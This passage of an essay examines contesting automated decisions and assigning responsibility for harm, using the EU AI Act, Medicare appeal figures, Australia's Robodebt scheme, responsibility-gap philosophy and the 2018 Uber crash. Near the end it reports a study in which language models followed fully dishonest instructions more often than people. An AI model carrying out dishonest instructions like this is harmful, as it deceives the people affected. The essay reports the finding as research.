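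It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk were postponed to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, proposes that people who then suspect a breach of the AI Act complain to the authority that enforces it. This could get a faulty system fixed, but the authority would be checking whether the organisation broke the Act, not whether somebody should have received a benefit.

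Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, comes closest to a right to contest, though the smallest companies are exempt. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. These requirements guarantee some human involvement, but "alone" leaves the same loophole as "solely" in the GDPR, and moderators still can't change the rules they apply.

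### The refusals nobody appeals

Appeal figures are often the only public evidence of how good an institution's decisions are, and they are easy to misread. For example, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals (about 380,000).

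People are more likely to appeal a refusal if they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a great deal to lose, so the success of four in five appeals doesn't show that four in five refusals were wrong. The 380,000 reversals amount to 9.3 percent of all refusals, and nobody has reconsidered the 3.6 million that went unchallenged. The same caution applies to patients suing UnitedHealth, who draw a similar conclusion from that company's reversals.

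Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of those that insurers reverse, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every refusal that survives an appeal was right, the error rate for all refusals is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u* = 0.093 + 0.885 × *u*

| If this share of unappealed refusals was wrong | then this share of all refusals was wrong |
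|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |

The published figures are consistent with every row. Even 9 percent isn't a firm minimum, because KFF notes that some reversals may only mean the first request lacked the required paperwork. The true figure could also be higher than the formula gives, since the insurer hears these appeals itself and may uphold some bad refusals. The data cover all these requests, whether or not an insurer used AI, so they don't measure the software's accuracy.

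The reversal rate is hard to interpret on its own, as figures from traditional Medicare show. In 2022, people appealed 19.6 percent of refusals for certain ambulance journeys and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals but won 63.9 percent of those appeals. Perhaps people appealed equipment refusals only when they were almost sure to win, or perhaps those refusals were more often wrong.

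An insurer could estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by having independent clinicians decide a random sample of them again, using the full medical records. Suppose they checked 400 and found 60 wrong, or 15 percent. Once appealed refusals are included, the error rate for all refusals would be about 23 percent, plus or minus roughly 3 points. That would be bad, but far lower than 80 percent.

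### The steps of a usable appeal

Stewart describes five ways in which a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, can't obtain evidence, has nowhere to take the case, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins without anything changing. The housing benefit office can address all of them with this procedure:

1. *Tell the tenant in time.* The office sends the refusal before it takes effect, in a language she reads, with a deadline and a phone number that a person answers. If she already receives the benefit, payments continue until somebody decides the appeal.
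2. *Show her the evidence.* She gets the income figure, the payslip it came from, the limit, and the relevant parts of the decision record without having to ask.
3. *Let her test the result.* Stewart proposes a right to run a case again with different data, without seeing how the model works. An adviser could remove the £720 bonus and see the refusal turn into an approval. People could use such a tool to learn what to hide, so the office still has to check the documents.
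4. *Make it easy to object.* She can appeal by phone, on paper or at the counter, and a free adviser can do it for her. She can raise facts that the form didn't ask about.
5. *Give the case to someone new.* This reviewer took no part in the refusal or in setting the rule. They read the full file and hear the tenant before they see what the software or the first caseworker concluded. The office publishes the grounds on which an appeal succeeds.
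6. *Let the reviewer change both the case and the rule.* The reviewer pays the claim and suspends the payslip rule. The benefits manager then has two weeks to justify the rule in writing or replace it. A suspension is safer than letting the reviewer write a new rule immediately, because one sympathetic case can be a poor guide to thousands of others. If the rule comes from an act of parliament, the reviewer can't suspend it, but can report the problem publicly to the ministry.
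7. *Answer her by a fixed date.* The reviewer replies to each of her arguments and explains how to go to a tribunal or ombudsman if she still disagrees. If the office misses the date, it pays her until it replies, and doesn't ask for the money back.
8. *Find the other tenants.* The office searches its records for everyone whose bonus it counted as monthly pay, and reopens their claims without waiting for them to appeal.

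## Assigning responsibility for harm

Reopening the claims of every tenant whose bonus the office misread would get those tenants their money, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for the rule. The vendor may have written it, a manager approved it, and dozens of caseworkers signed the refusals. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it easier for everyone in such a chain to avoid answering for a harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a team that includes Nissenbaum, return to her four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

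- *Many hands.* So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
- *Bugs.* Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame.
- *Blaming the computer.* Once people can point to the machine, they stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim the rights to their software while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for the damage.

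Machine learning makes some of these excuses more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. Somebody decided that this was accurate enough to use on patients, but the developers can still describe any missed tumour as an expected error, as if the error rate were outside human control.

### Robodebt

Three of the four barriers, all except bugs, appeared in Australia's Robodebt scheme, though its software was much simpler than a trained model. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had received too much in benefits. According to the Royal Commission findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income each recipient had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the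 software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Software that averages the A$13,000 over the whole year records an income of A$500 for every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and raises a debt of A$2,600 that the person does not owe.

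Welfare recipients had to disprove debts raised under Robodebt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) conclude in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that many people effectively had no way to contest them.

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, the Department of Social Services had the legal expertise, and the tax office supplied the data. A government summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, shows how a legal warning was lost between them. In 2014 Social Services lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. After Social Services raised the problem again in January 2015, Human Services removed the references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to Cabinet ministers in March stated there would be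 "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission could reconstruct this because it had the power to demand emails and question officials, which a recipient with a debt notice did not.

The software produced wrong debts while working as its designers intended. In 2014 Human Services found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but a later pilot suggested that 60 percent of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts. Murray and colleagues argue that the harm was entirely predictable because the method was so simple.

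IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Although the nickname "Robodebt" implies that a machine was to blame, people chose to remove the compliance officers who had previously examined the files, because the predicted savings depended on it. Reinstating them would not necessarily have helped. A whistle-blower said in 2017 that staff were instructed not to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided, which would have made their review nominal.

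Outside scrutiny also failed to stop the scheme. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt. Human Services did not appeal but kept using averages for more than two years. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, Social Services officials withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false account of how the departments had dealt with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research that blames the lack of an auditable layer between policy and operation, with no escalation channel or published criteria for testing a decision. Such a layer might well have helped recipients, but it would have done less about officials who hid correct written legal advice.

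Nissenbaum's point about ownership without liability concerned software companies, but in the Robodebt case the government owned the system and still resisted liability. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cites a February 2020 Guardian report that the government denied having a duty of care to welfare recipients. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

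Compensation for the harm itself came more slowly. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, but SBS reports that the settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That averages A$3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

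Taxpayers ultimately funded the government's settlements, and paying compensation is different from being held accountable for what happened. The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation of possible corruption. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, investigators cleared four of corrupt conduct but found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 during work on the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be referred to prosecutors, because key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence is too weak.

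Senior officials can also escape consequences by leaving their jobs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Robodebt had plenty of people to hold responsible, since officials understood the rule and could have stopped it. Andreas Matthias was concerned with machines that learn, whose makers can't foresee what they will do. His argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) runs roughly as follows:

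1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it. This requires knowing how it would behave and being able to make it behave otherwise.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its original program, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
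5. For some of the harm it causes, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

The first premise is too strong if it requires people to predict every output. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite, but is responsible for letting a dangerous dog run loose. Similarly, a vendor may not know which housing benefit claims its model will get wrong, but can find out by testing that it gets about 50 in 1,000 wrong. Whoever deploys the model accepts that risk and can be held responsible for doing so.

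A narrower form of the argument still holds. Suppose the developer and the office both test the model thoroughly, and it still rejects a group of tenants because of an obscure feature of how their employer prints payslips. If no reasonable test would have found the problem, it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame.

### Four kinds of gap

Blame is only part of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The table applies them to the housing benefit office.

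| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How the office could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame or punishment for a wrong | Everyone took reasonable care, but the model still wrongly refused 300 tenants |
| Moral accountability | Understanding one's own conduct and explaining it to others | A caseworker can't tell the tenant why they agreed with the score |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to citizens and public forums | The office can't tell the city council how the vendor's model ranks claims |
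| Active responsibility | Knowing one's duties to prevent harm, and being able and motivated to fulfil them | The vendor and the office each assume that the other checks error rates by group |

One remedy won't close all four responsibility gaps. A more explainable model might help the caseworker talk to the tenant, but it doesn't require anyone to check the error rates. Robodebt lacked public accountability and active responsibility, even though investigators eventually found some people culpable.

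In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that new technology creates a gap in responsibility. He argues that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover such technology, and can extend even to the machines. We can correct or restrict a faulty system, much as we respond to people who aren't fully to blame for what they do. But someone still has to give the person harmed an explanation and compensation, because correcting the system provides neither.

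Peter Königs, who is more cautious, asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) exactly when these gaps occur and why they would be bad, and he finds the usual answers unconvincing. The first question is a good one, since many supposed gaps turn out to involve a person who took a foolish risk. The second is strongest against culpability gaps. If the office pays the tenant and fixes the model, she may be hardly worse off even though nobody deserved punishment. But gaps in public accountability and active responsibility are plainly bad, because wrong refusals continue when nobody has to explain them or feels obliged to look for them.

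John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or harms somebody, and whoever decides has to live with having done so. For example, an official may have one flat to offer and two homeless families who need it. Handing the choice to software could spare the official that burden.

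That relief has some value, but it benefits the official, and the family without a flat is still homeless. The family can reasonably ask why the software ranked them lower, and whoever chose its criteria made the tragic choice in advance for every family. Danaher's argument may therefore justify freeing the official from guilt, but the institution still has to explain its decision.

### Meaningful human control

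Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven earlier proposed a standard for preventing such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The standard has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

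A hospital might use AI to draft reports on head scans, which a clinician then signs. To test tracking, we can change a relevant detail, such as a recent operation in the patient's notes, and see whether the report changes as it should. To test tracing, we look for a person with the necessary understanding. The results depend on how the hospital arranges this work.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
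|---|---|---|
| The clinician signs 200 drafts a shift without seeing the notes, and doesn't know which bleeds the AI tends to miss | Fails if the AI ignores the notes | Fails for the clinician, and may lead to the manager who set the workload |
| The clinician reads the scan and the notes, has practised on the AI's known errors, and can rewrite the draft | Passes | Passes |
| The AI issues some reports alone, within limits that the head of radiology tested and takes responsibility for | Passes if the AI refers every unsuitable case to a person | Passes for the head of radiology |

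The clinician with 200 drafts probably knows who will be blamed, but tracing also requires understanding the system, and signing a report doesn't provide that understanding. In the last arrangement, both conditions can hold without anyone signing individual reports. A signature is therefore neither sufficient for meaningful control nor always necessary, although the law may still require one.

The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count. A hospital may want fast reports while its patients want careful ones. Robodebt responded very well to the government's wish for savings, and several officials understood what it did. It fails the tracking test only because the relevant reasons also include the law and the needs of people on benefits. Whoever applies the test should write down which reasons the system must respond to, so that others can object.

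### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology rather than the person. The clinician with 200 drafts is in this position.

In the best-known example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while driving itself. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official investigation. Uber expected its driver to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake the whole time the software was driving. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian.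 It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time.

The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The driver was therefore partly at fault, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, but this is slightly overstated, because Uber settled with the victim's family. The case still fits Elish's concept, because Uber designed a job that people do badly and gave the driver almost no warning, yet faced no criminal charge.

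Cooper and colleagues call the same tactic "the human user as scapegoat". An institution can use it even when the reviewer made a real mistake, because that mistake draws attention away from the caseload, the screen design and the missing alarm.

### Whether easier explanation makes blame harder

Chiodo and colleagues also think designers face an unavoidable trade-off. Consulting a person many times makes a program's result easier to explain, but each answer affects what happens next, so a longer exchange makes it harder to tell which answer or which part of the program caused the harm. If the person makes only one decision, at the end, their influence is clear but the program's reasoning may be hidden.

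Causes become harder to separate when a program combines several people's judgments. Suppose three caseworkers each answer one question about a tenant's claim, and the program refuses the claim if at least two answers are unfavourable. If exactly two are unfavourable, changing either one would reverse the refusal, so both caseworkers who gave those answers made a difference. If all three are unfavourable, changing any single answer would leave the refusal in place, so each caseworker could truthfully say that the tenant would have been refused anyway.

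The office can still see from the record that the three answers together produced the refusal. The problem gets worse if each answer determines the next question. The office can rerun the case with a different first answer, but the program may then ask a question that nobody answered, and no log can show what the caseworker would have said.

But blame doesn't depend only on causal influence. If the caseworker had a duty to open the payslip before answering the second question and didn't, they broke that duty whatever the program did next. A detailed record makes such a breach easier to prove. Clear duties can therefore make it easier to say who failed, even when more interaction makes each contribution harder to measure. The Uber crash also counts against the trade-off. Chiodo and colleagues classify the driver's role as trivial monitoring, where they expect human influence to be clear, yet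 they consider the allocation of blame in that case badly wrong.

Victims can still be compensated when nobody can tell which party caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one of the employers.

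Parliament's version would suit the tenant better. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs her £3,000, and the vendor contributed 60 percent of the risk and the office 40 percent. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, proportional liability leaves her with £1,200. Under Parliament's version, the office pays her £3,000, and the risk of not recovering £1,800 from the vendor falls on the office that chose it rather than on her.

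### How people judge and behave

Reviewers will also consider how others might judge them. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine being jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some learned that AI had caught the problem, some that AI had missed it too, and some that no AI was involved.

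When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and no AI was used, about 56 percent of participants sided with the patient. When AI had caught the bleed, about 73 percent did. For a missed lung cancer, the figure rose from about 65 to 79 percent. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants were not reliably more lenient than when no AI was used.

This could encourage reviewers to agree with the software defensively. By the earlier formula for overrides, a reviewer who faces equal penalties for both kinds of mistake should override once the output is more likely wrong than right. If a greater risk of losing in court raises the penalty for a mistaken override by 30 percent, roughly the increase in the brain bleed case, the probability of error needed to justify an override rises from 50 percent to 1.3/2.3, or about 57 percent. This modest shift could lead to many more unnecessary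 tests over thousands of scans.

Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced support for the patient to about 49 percent in the brain bleed case, but only to about 73 percent in the cancer case. A hospital that publishes its AI's false alarm rate may therefore protect clinicians who have good reasons to disagree with the AI. Real juries would also hear experts and discuss the case, so these figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in court.

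People who give instructions to software may feel less responsible than those who do the work themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting by writing explicit rules for a program, about 75 percent were honest. When they only set a general goal for the program, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20 percent were honest.

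In the die-roll task, a vague goal let people profit from a lie without asking for one. A benefits manager who tells a vendor to "maximise savings" is in a similar position, and the people who demanded savings from Robodebt without asking how the software would find them may have been too. The comparison is loose, since lying about a die roll has no victim and a budget target may be legitimate.

The researchers also had people and language models carry out other people's instructions. The models followed fully dishonest instructions far more often than the people did. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but their refusals would not stop a manager from choosing a convenient goal. Replacing staff with software can also remove people who might have refused an improper order.

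### Assigning duties before the software goes live

An institution can prevent many disputes about blame by assigning duties while everyone can still refuse them. Each duty should go to whoever controls the thing that could go wrong.

| Who | What they control | What they must do | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the screen design and the updates | Test for foreseeable errors, disclose known weaknesses, and give notice of changes | Faults they knew about or should have found |
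| Buyer | Whether to use the software, and on what terms | Test it on the office's own claims, and secure access to records and the right to switch it off | Using it for claims it doesn't suit |
| Manager | Rules, thresholds, goals and caseloads | Set lawful goals, provide the conditions for effective review, and act on warnings and appeals | Bad rules, impossible workloads and ignored warnings |
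| Reviewer | The decision in a single case | Read the evidence, correct errors and report patterns | Carelessness in a case they had the means to judge |

Suppose the software counts annual bonuses as monthly pay because of a default setting, which the developer described in the manual. The buyer never tested a claim with a bonus. A caseworker reports the problem in March, but the manager does nothing until June. The office wrongly refuses 200 tenants before the report and another 100 after it. The buyer is responsible for failing to test, which contributed to all 300 refusals, and the manager shares responsibility for the last 100. The developer met the duty to disclose, but may still have to justify the default. The caseworkers are at fault only where the payslip marked the bonus as annual, they had time to read it, and they could have corrected the figure.

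The office should pay all 300 tenants in full before it argues with the vendor. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. Strict liability would also cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, so a tenant would never bear the loss from a responsibility gap.

A written list of duties can create a moral crumple zone. The vendor's lawyers may assign every duty to the buyer, whose managers may then pass them on to reviewers. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) warns that when people use a system because their employer requires it, or without understanding it, everyone involved can end up inadequately accountable. A reviewer's signature on a list of duties does little to establish accountability in those circumstances.

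The list therefore needs a rule that a duty applies to someone only while they have the information, time and authority to carry it out. If someone else takes any of these away, the duty moves to that person. For example, if a 12-minute review catches 80 of every 100 errors and a 3-minute review catches 30, a manager who switches to the shorter review is responsible for the 50 errors that reviewers no longer catch. The manager should sign off on that figure before the shorter reviews begin.
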